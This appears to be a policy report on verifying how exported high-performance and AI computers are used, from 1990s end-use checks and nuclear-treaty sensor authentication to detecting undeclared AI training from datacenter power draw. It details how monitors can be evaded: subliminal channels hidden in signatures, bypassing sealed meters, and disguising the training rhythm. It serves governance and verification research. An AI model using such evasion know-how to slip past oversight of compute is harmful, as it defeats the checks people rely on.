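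By then, most exports did not require a plan, because a plan was a condition of a license and almost 96% of the high-performance computers exported in the two years before the report needed no license. The government had relaxed its controls in January 1996, and the number of licenses it approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Officials still visited some exported computers. The visits established that a computer was where it was supposed to be, and had not been moved to a weapons laboratory, for example, but not what it was being used for. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a computer's use is easy to conceal and that the visitors couldn't determine it, partly because they had no computer training. GAO added that an expert could learn more from the data inside the machine, but that this would be costly and intrusive.

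Some governments would not admit American officials to do the checks. The United Kingdom, Germany and France carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. China allowed no checks until June 1998, when it reached an arrangement with the United States whose terms the Clinton administration did not publish. According to the Cox report, China regarded American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries do the checking. American diplomats could attend only if invited. No check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived, so an end user could have waited until then to misuse it. A Commerce official described a somewhat better arrangement to the committee, in which the Chinese ministry did the checking with the US commercial attaché present. By mid-November 1998 the two countries had completed one check.

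Critics contested the Cox report mainly for its claims about Chinese espionage. The report's findings on what a visit could prove come from GAO, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence on that point.

A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that Commerce had completed checks on 104, or 27%, of the 390 high-performance computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that it had to check. All 104 checks were "favorable", meaning that someone had seen the computer and nothing contradicted the terms of its export. Nearly two-thirds of the other 286 exports involved China. Commerce thought it futile to ask to visit computers that had reached China before the 1998 arrangement.

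The perfect score offers limited reassurance because the 104 checks were far from a random sample. They excluded a check that had found that two computers might have gone to a military user, because Commerce had not completed it. The unvisited machines were also concentrated in a country that particularly worried U.S. officials.

A 1997 case shows how unreliable a buyer's paperwork could be. A Hong Kong reseller had delivered a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute in the Chinese city of Changsha, which it understood to be an educational institution. A senior Commerce official asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute. According to the Cox report, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military links, but later reported that the real buyer was a company with such links, that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the institute did not exist. The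 computer went back to the United States that November. The case did not involve usage logs, but the buyer's side had supplied the false statements, and an outside inquiry exposed them.

Defenders of log-based inspection could fairly reply that the United States hardly tried it. The record contains much better evidence of official neglect than of forged logs. GAO also asked government agencies about violations, and they offered no evidence that countries of concern had secretly made their American computers more powerful, but the agencies had few ways of finding out. A case in which somebody read the logs is more useful for judging the logs themselves.

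### The log reviewer in Beijing

Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee, spent years in Beijing tuning the supercomputers IBM had sold to the China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service. The export license required a US citizen to check the logs, and IBM gave Christidis the job. He told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that the job made him a kind of supercomputer policeman.

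Each time a program ran, the system recorded its name, how long it took and other details. Every three months Christidis compiled these entries by user and application, sorted the applications into categories and wrote a report. He sent it to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Embassy staff visited him from time to time, and people from the Defense Department occasionally did too. He remembered having "all the logs from everywhere" and "all the keys", and he never saw anything remotely suspicious.

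This is the best case for relying on logs. Christidis did not work for the weather service, so its managers couldn't order him to approve a false entry. He also knew the work. Someone who has spent months making a forecasting program run faster knows roughly how long it should take and who normally runs it, and would probably wonder about an unfamiliar program that occupied half the machine every weekend. He was also on site, so he could ask the person who had submitted it. The embassy officials who visited other computers had none of these advantages.

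The customer's ordinary duties may have helped him too. A weather service has to produce forecasts on time every day, and a large secret job would compete with the forecasts for computing time. People outside the building could see that forecasts were late, whatever the logs contained. This protection would be weaker at a university, where results aren't usually due at a fixed time each day.

He was only partly independent, however. IBM, which wanted to keep selling computers to China, paid him and passed his reports to the government. His main job was to help the customer whose logs he was checking. Nothing in his account suggests that these ties affected his judgment, but an inspector relying on a stranger's reports would have to allow for the possibility that they did.

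The logs also could not have shown him everything. He remarked that nobody would name a program "NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe", so he had to go through the entries in detail. A weapons program under the name of a weather model would have been harder to spot, especially as both calculate how fluids move. If someone had restarted part of the machine without logging, there would have been no entry at all. His holding the keys would have made this more difficult, but he can't have watched the computer day and night, and its owner had physical possession of it. His logs also could not show what ran on China's other supercomputers.

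Repeated checks help against a careless cheater. If Christidis had, hypothetically, a 30% chance of noticing a clumsy misuse each quarter, his chance of missing it in all eight reviews over two years would be 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. But this calculation assumes that the reviews are independent. A disguise that satisfied him in March would probably satisfy him in June for the same reason, and then eight clean reports would be little better evidence than one.

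The weather service may well have had nothing to hide. The Next Platform argued that China would not have chosen an IBM machine for classified work when Chinese manufacturers could supply others. That is plausible, but it makes the case a weaker test of the logs. If nobody tried to cheat, Christidis's clean reports were correct, but they are not evidence that he would have caught someone who did.

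### Safeguards built into the machine

In the 1990s, engineers also tried to make the computer itself enforce or record the license terms. The Cox report lists four technologies that were in advanced development in the United States in 1994.

The most restrictive measure was a version of the UNIX operating system that would run only programs approved in advance. It suited customers with a fixed set of tasks, such as weather centers and banks, but would be a nuisance for researchers who write new programs every week. An owner with physical access could also try to defeat it by installing an ordinary operating system.

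A second idea was the "black box", a recorder inside the computer like the flight recorder in an aircraft. It might store its data on write-once optical disks, so nobody could later change an entry. As with the tamper-evident logs described earlier, the owner could still feed it false data, and could also try to disconnect it.

"Meltdown" software would have made the computer stop working unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times. This would have given the exporter leverage over a customer that refused an inspection. But it would not have detected a forbidden program, and the customer could have run one until the next update was due.

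Finally, automated audit tools would search huge activity logs for the few events that deserved a person's attention. They were the most promising of the four, according to the Cox report, and would have saved someone like Christidis a lot of time. But they would have had the same blind spots as a human reader of the operator's logs.

None of the four safeguards had proved to be at once cheap, able to detect most illegal activity, and hard for a determined adversary to evade. The authorities doubted that such safeguards would be widely used soon.

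Goodman and colleagues proposed changing who collected the records. Western managers working at a Russian computing center would gather the logs at first, and as trust grew, the system could send them automatically over a satellite link. The first stage resembles the arrangement in Beijing. The second is cheaper and less intrusive, and it would get the logs out of the building before anyone had much time to edit them. But it also removes the person who might notice that the machine is busy when its logs show it idle. The link could replace the manager only if the operator could not tamper with the instrument sending the logs.

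### A licensed GPU system in Saudi Arabia

The closest current equivalent is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. The GPU section of its supercomputer, Shaheen III, contains 2,800 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to KAUST's user guide *Shaheen III GPU*. Zawya's *Saudi KAUST unveils Shaheen III the most powerful supercomputer in Middle East* reports that the university took ownership of the chips in October 2025, in compliance with US export license conditions.

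In its policy paper *Verifying the Stack* (2026), the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the "third-party security consultant" for these GPUs, with the Commerce Department's approval. The firm recommends making such consultants a regular part of large AI exports. It acknowledges that it is arguing for more of the work it already does and asks readers to take this into account. Neither Commerce nor KAUST appears to have published a statement that names the consultant or sets out its powers.

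Alvarez & Marsal want the outside party to monitor continuously, escalate problems and report to the government in a form the government has validated. If Shaheen III's consultant does all this, its work goes well beyond a quarterly audit. Alvarez & Marsal's paper also calls for regular hardware inventories and controls on exporting trained models. But its ideal is a system that "continuously generates the evidence of its own compliance", which would not satisfy an inspector who suspects the operator.

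KAUST has published detailed rules for two of its other systems, the section of Shaheen III with ordinary processors and a smaller cluster called Ibex. Much of KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) resembles a safeguard plan. It prohibits military and intelligence work, and its passages on rockets and nuclear facilities closely follow the old American wording. KAUST checks users against a US government list of restricted parties. Project leaders on Shaheen III must report all their activities on the machine to KAUST's own supercomputing laboratory at least every three months.

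Staff in the university's legal office also screen Shaheen III's users and administrators and review research proposals, according to a KAUST job advertisement reposted on the recruitment site Tanqeeb. Screening the administrators is a sensible addition, but the university employs both them and the screeners.

Users of the GPU section log in through a virtual desktop, and KAUST restricts their access while they are traveling in certain countries. Anyone who wants more than 64 GPUs, about 2% of the machine, must justify the request and show that their program can use them. This makes it hard for a dishonest user to take over much of the machine, but KAUST sets the limit and decides on exceptions, so the limit does not constrain KAUST.

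The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorizes much larger exports, allowing G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced NVIDIA chips. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends that Commerce publicize these requirements. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the reports rely only on the companies' own records.

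For some other chip exports, a Commerce rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires an independent laboratory to confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. The foreign buyer does not control this test, so it is better evidence than a signed promise. But because the test only covers the chips' capabilities before export, it cannot show how the buyer uses them.

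At Shaheen III, the consultant's ability to check on KAUST depends largely on where it gets its data. If it works from logs that KAUST collects, it is in much the same position as Christidis, with better software and more frequent access. Instruments that KAUST cannot alter unnoticed would let it check those logs against its own measurements. Commerce does not appear to have said publicly which arrangement it approved.

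## Making instruments trustworthy inside the inspected party's building

Nuclear treaties created a need for such instruments long before anyone proposed inspecting AI. Around 1970, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began working out how to check compliance with a treaty banning nuclear tests. The inspector would place sensors, such as seismometers, inside the other country, which could tamper with the readings on their way out. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, presented a complete scheme in his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He called the inspected state the "host" and the inspector the "monitor", and assumed that both were deceitful.

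The inspector worries that the state will forge readings, alter them, or hide a test by resending readings from the week before, when there was no test. The state worries that the inspector will use the sensor to spy by having it transmit more than the agreed readings. Encrypting the readings would increase the state's suspicion, because the state could not tell what was leaving its territory.

### Readings the inspected state can read but not forge

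Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained why an ordinary cipher cannot satisfy both the inspector and the inspected state. In his example, a sensor takes a 48-bit reading (a bit is a 0 or a 1), adds 16 zeros, and encrypts the whole message. The inspector decrypts the message and accepts it only if it contains the 16 zeros. A forger without the key has a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of producing a message that passes. But the state also wants the key, so that it can check the messages for smuggled information. An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a state that can read the messages can also forge them. If the inspector handed over each key only after the message had been sent, the state could detect smuggled information only after it had left.

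A cipher with two keys removes the conflict. The sensor keeps the encrypting key, and the state gets the decrypting key in advance. The state decrypts each message, confirms that it contains only the agreed reading, and passes it on, but it can't forge one. The digital signatures described earlier achieve the same result more simply, because the reading is sent unencrypted with the signature alongside it.

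A signature does not stop the state from recording a genuine message and sending it again. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz 2019) describes a Sandia sensor protocol that puts a counter in every message. If message 5,021 arrives twice, one is a copy, and if message 5,023 comes right after 5,021, message 5,022 is missing.

Public-key signatures also help when the two sides take a dispute to a third party. If the inspector and the sensor shared one secret key, the inspector could have forged any incriminating reading, and a neutral country would have no reason to believe it. Anyone can check a public-key signature, and Draelos recommends the method for multinational monitoring in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

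However, an inspector who built the sensor may have kept a copy of its private key. Simmons addressed this in 1988 by linking two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party. A forger would then need every party's cooperation, and each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

Simmons had also found a way for a sensor to hide a message in the signature itself. Some signature methods use a fresh random number r for each message, and a dishonest sensor can replace r with a secret message. The example below uses Taher ElGamal's signature method with tiny numbers ("mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23). The numbers 23 and 5 are public, and the signing key, 7, is secret.

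```
reading = 10, hidden message r = 9
x = 5^9 mod 23 = 11
10 = 7 × 11 + 9 × y (mod 22), which gives y = 17
signature = (11, 17)
```

The signature passes every public check. An inspector who knows the secret 7 can solve the same equation for r instead of y and recover the 9. With realistic numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the reading. Cryptographers later designed systems that provably prevent such a channel, but the state still has to verify that the box in its building runs one of them.

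*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a more recent device for monitoring warheads, the "Red Box", which gives the inspected state a further safeguard. It checks that data came from genuine sensors, signs them and gives them to the state, which can black out sensitive parts before forwarding the rest. A computing center's operator might want the same option for network data that could reveal its models. The inspector would have to limit what the operator may black out, because otherwise the operator could hide evidence of a violation.

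### How the IAEA protects an instrument

Simmons's scheme assumes a working data-collection system and deals only with manipulation of the data. A signing sensor in the state's own building also needs physical protection. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) calls systems that depend on a secret key "brittle" because an adversary who extracts the key can sign anything.

The IAEA has a standard procedure for protecting the instruments it leaves running in nuclear plants. It starts with a vulnerability review, in which the agency's own experts or an outside party look for ways to defeat an instrument before the agency authorizes it. The reviewers assume that the adversary is "the facility operator with the support of the host nation" (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008, *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*).

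*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists what that adversary can do. It knows everything about the instrument except the passwords and secret keys, and it can probably get a copy to practice on. It may know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. If it damages the housing while breaking in, it can manufacture an exact replacement. It can also leave the instrument alone and change what the instrument measures, for example by placing shielding near a radiation detector.

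The reviewers should not be the people who built the instrument. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues report in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* that reviewers work under a different country's support program from the one developing the instrument. They recommend another review after any modification. They also observe that most equipment is fairly safe from tampering once its owner has installed it, but an inspection instrument is in the adversary's building for as long as it is in use.

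The designers then try to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. An adversary can change unsigned data anywhere along a cable, so everything before the signing point needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, a sealed housing that shows whether anyone has opened it. Signed data can travel over unprotected cables, and in at least one installation they travel over the host country's own network and are stored on its computers.

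Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where long, unenclosed cables carried the sensors' signals to the electronics that digitized them. When someone discovered the flaw, installers had to fit several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit in the finished building. They could pull the cable through only a limited length of conduit at a time, so the line also needed sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had to check all the seals. Digitizing the signals nearer the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

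A seal on a cabinet door does not reveal a hole drilled through the back, so the housing itself has to show damage. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several ways to do this. Anodized aluminum has a surface layer that a cut visibly breaks, ceramic shatters, and optical fibers in a wall stop carrying light when cut. Inspectors can also coat the walls of a whole room. However, ordinary work in a plant scratches housings, and the back of a large cabinet may be out of sight. Detectors that run continuously can avoid some of these problems but need electricity. In the protocol Brotz describes, the enclosure destroys the private key when it detects tampering, so an intruder who gets in can no longer sign anything.

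The protection must also cover shipping and storage, because an adversary needs only one unguarded period with the instrument. An ordinary locked cabinet is not enough. After the instrument is installed, inspectors return to examine the enclosures systematically and at random. They need an escort from the operator each time, and sometimes scaffolding to reach a surface.

Every system also has a recovery plan for re-establishing its authenticity after a possible compromise. Without one, a broken seal could start a long argument about which of the instrument's readings still count.

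Tolk and Zendel write that people often ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the IAEA's instruments or data, and that the only valid answer is "I don't know" if the instruments lack adequate protection.

### Sharing instruments with the operator

All this protection is expensive, and the operator of a modern plant already has good instruments. The IAEA therefore accepts some joint-use equipment, which it shares with the operator or the state. Its agreements with states also require it to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. Sharing can save money, reduce the time people spend near radiation, and give inspectors data they could not easily get with separate instruments.

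Sharing an instrument with the operator or state can weaken the IAEA's independence. The operator or state learns exactly how the instrument performs, which makes the instrument easier to defeat. If it receives the data directly, it also knows when the instrument has failed. Outsiders may doubt that the IAEA reached its own conclusion. The extra protection a shared instrument needs may also cost more than sharing saves.

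The IAEA's rules therefore leave the inspectors in control of a shared instrument. The agency's head of safeguards must approve each arrangement, and the instrument needs a second vulnerability analysis that considers how the parties will share it. The operator may touch it only when an inspector is present, and only the IAEA may install updates. Partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often let the partners alter the equipment or the data.

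The operator may also have to make its declaration before it sees the readings, because every instrument has some error. Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms of material and the shared instrument reads 99.6. If the operator sees this number first, it can declare 99.6, remove 0.4 kilograms and leave no discrepancy. If it has to declare first, it doesn't know whether the instrument will read high or low. The same rule would make sense for a shared power meter at a computing center. If the operator knew that the meter was reading 1% low, it could leave that much electricity out of its declaration.

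The IAEA's biggest experiment with sharing instruments was at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. A forum of international experts had recommended joint use because money and space were short. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that joint use proved difficult and expensive. Most of the installed systems had been designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost considerably. The paper advises the operator, the state and the IAEA to have independent instruments wherever possible, but accepts that a crowded plant will always force some sharing. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) gives milder advice, saying only that solely owned instruments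 may be the better choice.

The IAEA still plans to share equipment extensively at J-MOX, a fuel plant on the same site, and in 2006 it set up a joint technical committee to review shared equipment at every stage. But *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues) reports that the IAEA has yet to determine how to securely split the signal from one of the operator's instruments and authenticate its copy. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sandia device for this purpose. It sits in the instrument's signal path, as near the sensor as possible, and gives inspectors an authenticated byte-for-byte copy without disturbing the plant. Its developers tested it at Springfields, a nuclear fuel site in the United Kingdom.

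Inspectors may also use an operator's unprotected data to check consistency. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, they copied readings by hand from paper charts for 25 tanks and used them to resolve discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson argue that coordinating a forgery across several paper recorders would have taken the operator great effort. That argument was reasonable for paper records but does not hold for digital ones, because a program can forge many of them consistently.

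### Applying the procedure to a supercomputer

The IAEA's procedure would suit a computing center best where an inspector's instrument can measure something directly. The instrument could be, for example, a power meter on a supply cable or an optical splitter, a component with no electronics that diverts part of the light in a fiber-optic cable to give the inspector a copy of the traffic. The inspector can seal the meter or splitter in one small box with its signing electronics, so that none of the operator's software handles the data before it is signed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors also install their own cameras in data centers, pointed at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies them.

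A software counter is a different kind of evidence because the operator's own system produces the number. If a modified sampler falsely reports 90 watts, a sealed signing box will sign the false number, and the signature will prove only which box sent it. Tolk and Zendel's rule is that data must be authenticated before an adversary can modify it. A number that originates inside the operator's chip would therefore have to be signed there, which is the purpose of chip attestation.

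The table compares five kinds of evidence in these terms.

| Evidence | Earliest point at which the inspector's equipment can sign it | What the operator can still falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Power on a supply cable | At the meter | The wiring, by running another cable around the meter |
| Traffic through an optical splitter | At the device that reads the diverted light | The traffic itself, or the route it takes |
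| Camera images | Inside the camera | Anything outside the picture |
| Activity reported by a GPU | After the operator's software has handled it | The number |
| Job record | After the scheduler has written it | The entry, or whether there is one |

The first three rows also have gaps, which resemble the shielding placed near a radiation detector. Even an accurate power meter is little use if a second, unmetered cable feeds 2,000 GPUs. At Rokkasho, inspectors traced and documented the critical pipes, and rechecked a random selection of rooms just before the builders permanently sealed them. They also recorded the pipe layout with a laser scanner so they could later check that it hadn't changed. Inspectors of a computing center would need to do something similar with power and network cables, and repeat it whenever the operator rebuilt part of the center.

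They would also have to decide how much equipment to enclose. Baker and colleagues think some network taps and sensors could be added to existing AI chips, but they say engineers have yet to develop or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof server housings. Sealing a meter barely affects a center's daily work, but if every server were sealed under the IAEA's joint-use rules, an inspector would have to be there whenever a technician replaced a failed part.

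Random inspection works well when a cheater has to open many housings. In the invented center with 8,000 GPUs, suppose that each server holds eight GPUs in a sealed housing, which makes 1,000 housings. To tamper with 2,000 GPUs, the operator would have to open 250 of them. If inspectors then examined ten at random, the chance that they would include at least one of the 250 is:

```
1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%
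```

This assumes that the inspectors recognize every opened housing they examine. If they recognize only half, the chance of detection falls to about 74%. Sampling does much less to protect the single housing around the main power meter. An inspector who examines a tenth of all housings has only a 10% chance of including that one, so inspectors should examine it on every visit.

### Electronics that both sides trust

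Both sides have to accept the electronics inside even a sealed power meter. The inspector needs to know that the electronics do not falsify readings, and the operator needs to know that they do not collect secrets. In most IAEA inspections, the inspectors design and build the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to check it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) considers a harder case, in which the object is a nuclear weapon component and the inspector must not see the detailed measurements. A computing center is probably closer to this case, because its network traffic can contain models, code and private data.

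Both the inspector and the inspected state want to be the last to examine the instrument in private, because neither can be sure that the other would leave it unchanged. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the instrument together and make several identical copies. The state examines all of them. The inspector then picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home, where its experts can run any test they like. The remaining copies stay under a joint seal as spares, and both sides test the chosen instrument together before using it.

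The random choice makes cheating risky. Suppose there are ten copies, the state has rigged five, and the inspector takes one home. The state gets away with it only if the copy in use is rigged and the one taken home is clean:

```
5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%
```

The chance that the inspector takes home a rigged copy is 50%. If the state rigs only one of the ten, its chance of exposure falls to 10%, but so does its chance of success. These figures assume that the inspector's experts can always recognize a rigged copy.

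MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that much of this procedure is undeveloped. How random selection would work in practice is poorly understood, and they knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a state might allow on its own site. An inspector would ideally test a warhead instrument on a source whose contents the host does not know, but this is hard to arrange in the host's building. A power meter should be easier to test, because the inspector can connect a device whose consumption is known. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, a more generous assumption than the IAEA makes in its vulnerability reviews.

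Random selection also cannot help if every copy has the same hidden flaw, which could happen if they all contain a chip from one compromised factory. The experts at home would have to find the flaw in the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could plant a malicious circuit in a component design that the chipmaker buys from another company, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or put a different chip inside a genuine-looking package. Software updates cannot repair any of these after installation.

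For now, an inspector and an operator who distrust each other have no established way to agree that a complex chip can be trusted. They can keep the shared part of an instrument as simple as possible, or follow Simmons's principle that each side should need to trust only what it supplied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* follows this principle with a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

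## Measuring power and other physical signals with the inspector's own instruments

A sealed power meter never handles the operator's code or data, but it can still reveal something about the work inside a building, because a chip cannot calculate without using electricity. Every operation switches transistors, and each switch costs a little energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the relation roughly like this:

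```
power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead
```

The overhead includes cooling and the power that idle machines use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, its voltage and where the data are stored in memory, all of which the operator controls. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can draw as much power as many that use little, and a meter can't distinguish the two, so the total power limits hidden work only weakly. How the power changes over time is more useful.

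If the meter also signs its readings, the operator loses two of its three ways to deceive the inspector, altering how data is collected and editing stored records. The third, running unrecorded work, is harder to deal with because the meter can't separate that work's power use from that of recorded work and doesn't measure power drawn through other cables. The operator also still controls what the machines do, so it can try to make training harder to recognize from its power use.

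Antennas, microphones and thermal cameras beside the racks could pick up other physical signals. Kimpson and colleagues mention all three but leave evaluating them to later work. Power has the advantage that every operation affects it.

### From the building to the chip

Electricity passes through transformers, backup supplies, distribution units and cables before it reaches a chip, and an inspector could measure it at any of these points. The table compares three measurement points for a center with 8,000 GPUs, eight to a server.

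| Position | What the readings show | Meters needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables feeding one GPU | Rapid changes within each training step | 8,000, or a sample | Most intrusive |
| Cable feeding one server | The power pattern of the work on eight GPUs | 1,000, or fewer if each covers a whole rack | Many housings to protect |
| Supply to the building | The sum of all the work, including any strong rhythm | One for each supply line | No way to tell which machines cause a pattern |

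Measuring closer to the chip gives the inspector more detail but also raises the risk of exposing the operator's secrets. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that used physical emissions to recover the structure of AI models, and even their parameters. An honest operator therefore has a good reason to prefer a meter at the edge of the building, where the signals of thousands of chips blend together.

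Random sampling could reduce the number of probes, as it does with sealed housings. If 2,000 of the 8,000 GPUs were used for secret training, at least one of 20 randomly placed probes would almost certainly be measuring one of them. This works only if the inspector can move the probes without warning or the operator cannot tell which housings contain one. Otherwise, the operator can keep the hidden training away from the probes.

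### The rhythm of training

A building's meter can be useful because large-scale training draws power in a repeating pattern. In each step, the GPUs process a batch of data, calculate how the model should change, and then exchange their results. None can start the next step until the exchange is finished. Calculating uses nearly the maximum power and exchanging uses much less, so the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together.

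*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes readings from a real job of this kind. Most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), and the engineers warn that these swings can reach the building's supply and the power grid. Inference does not create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

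In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who wrote the equation above, turn this difference into a test for undeclared training. The test assumes that the operator has declared inference and that the inspector has one trusted meter on the building. The main technical difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. A test for a single fixed frequency then loses the signal.

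Their solution is the Viterbi algorithm, which sonar analysts and gravitational-wave astronomers also use to follow faint, drifting tones. It takes a five-minute recording and cuts it into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical strength in that piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces that collects the highest total, with a penalty of one point for each move to a neighboring frequency. An invented example with three pieces and three frequencies shows the effect:

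```
            piece 1   piece 2   piece 3
0.94 Hz       0.2       0.4       2.1
0.88 Hz       0.3       2.0       0.5
0.81 Hz       1.9       0.6       0.2
```

A path that stays at one frequency collects at most 2.8 points. The path that climbs from 0.81 to 0.94 Hz collects 6.0 and loses 2 for its moves, which leaves 4.0, or 1.33 per piece. A full recording has 23^36 possible paths, but the algorithm only has to store the best path to each frequency at each step. Inference produces fluctuations too scattered for a smooth path to collect. In one example from the paper, a recording of inference scored 0.73 per piece, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

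All the recordings were simulated, because Kimpson and colleagues had no data from a real facility. They simulated training with a model that Ko and Zhu had published in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) to study the stability of power grids, and added the drift themselves. The high-power phase in Ko and Zhu's model fills 55–80% of each step, and the power drops by about 30% for the rest. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one from irregular noise, slow changes in load and short bursts for reading prompts. They did not check the inference model against measurements.

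In the main test, one large job used 90% of the computing power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs (which adjust an existing model) shared the rest. The tracker had to determine whether the large job was training or inference. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms, it detected every training run under moderate drift and 96% under extreme drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker still detected every run.

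A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and averaging over a full second had almost the same effect. Readings taken every few minutes would be useless for this purpose.

Power swings in real training can also be slower than the tracker expects. Choukse and colleagues describe swings at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) uses a trace, based on published readings, whose largest dips come about 22 seconds apart. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports a measured cycle of about 20 seconds. The two traces may come from the same recording, so they may not be independent evidence. Still, swings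 this slow are far below 0.3 Hz, and a 16-second piece is too short to contain even one cycle.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector can search lower frequencies by using longer pieces. Sixteen cycles of a 22-second rhythm take nearly six minutes, and 36 overlapping pieces of that length would take almost two hours. A month-long run is long enough for this, but the published detection and false-alarm rates do not cover rhythms this slow.

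### An operator that disguises the rhythm

Unlike an honest operator, one that cheats in secret has a reason to interfere with the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator that knows the tracker, its threshold and the meter's specifications, and tested eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker caught at least 95% of the runs. Adding random idle time hid at most 24% of runs, and at the setting that did so, training took 159% longer.

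The only disguise that hid most of the training was to vary the amount of work per step drastically. One version hid 55% of the five-minute windows and another hid 73%. Neither should slow the processing of data, but the model learns less from the same data because some steps use far more of it than a single update needs. When the researchers measured this loss on a small language model with 30 million parameters, the first version needed 267% more computation to reach the same quality, and the second needed 93% more. At those rates, the month-long hidden run in the earlier example would take about 110 days with the first version or 58 with the second.

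These overheads are less certain than the detection rates suggest. Better tuning reduced the 93% overhead to 81%. A standard formula for training efficiency gives an overhead of 53% to 184% for the first version, depending on how much data the model can usefully process in one step. That amount may differ between large and small models, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the overheads would be the same at full scale.

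A run that escapes most five-minute windows may still not escape for long. A day contains 288 windows, so an inspector who treated each alarm separately would get about three false ones a day from an honest building. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated inference windows that scored at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

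```
factor = 1 / (2 × √p)
```

A score just inside the top 1% gives a factor of 5, one just inside the top quarter gives 1, and the lowest possible score gives 0.5. The test multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows in a row that outscore all 5,000 would trigger it, because each gives a factor of about 35. In theory, the chance of ever flagging an honest building is below 0.1% if false alarms in different windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms.

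With the first version of the disguise, the combined test flagged 68% of the runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. With the second, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% after a day. Waiting longer would catch few of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not build up over time. Whether a run escaped detection depended strongly on the speed of its rhythm, which the simulation chose at random, so an operator that could choose a favorable speed might escape more often.

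The false-alarm rate also depends on how closely real inference resembles the simulated inference. Kimpson and colleagues suggest calibrating the tracker on periods when a facility is known to be running no training. An inspector would have to confirm the absence of training without relying on the operator's word.

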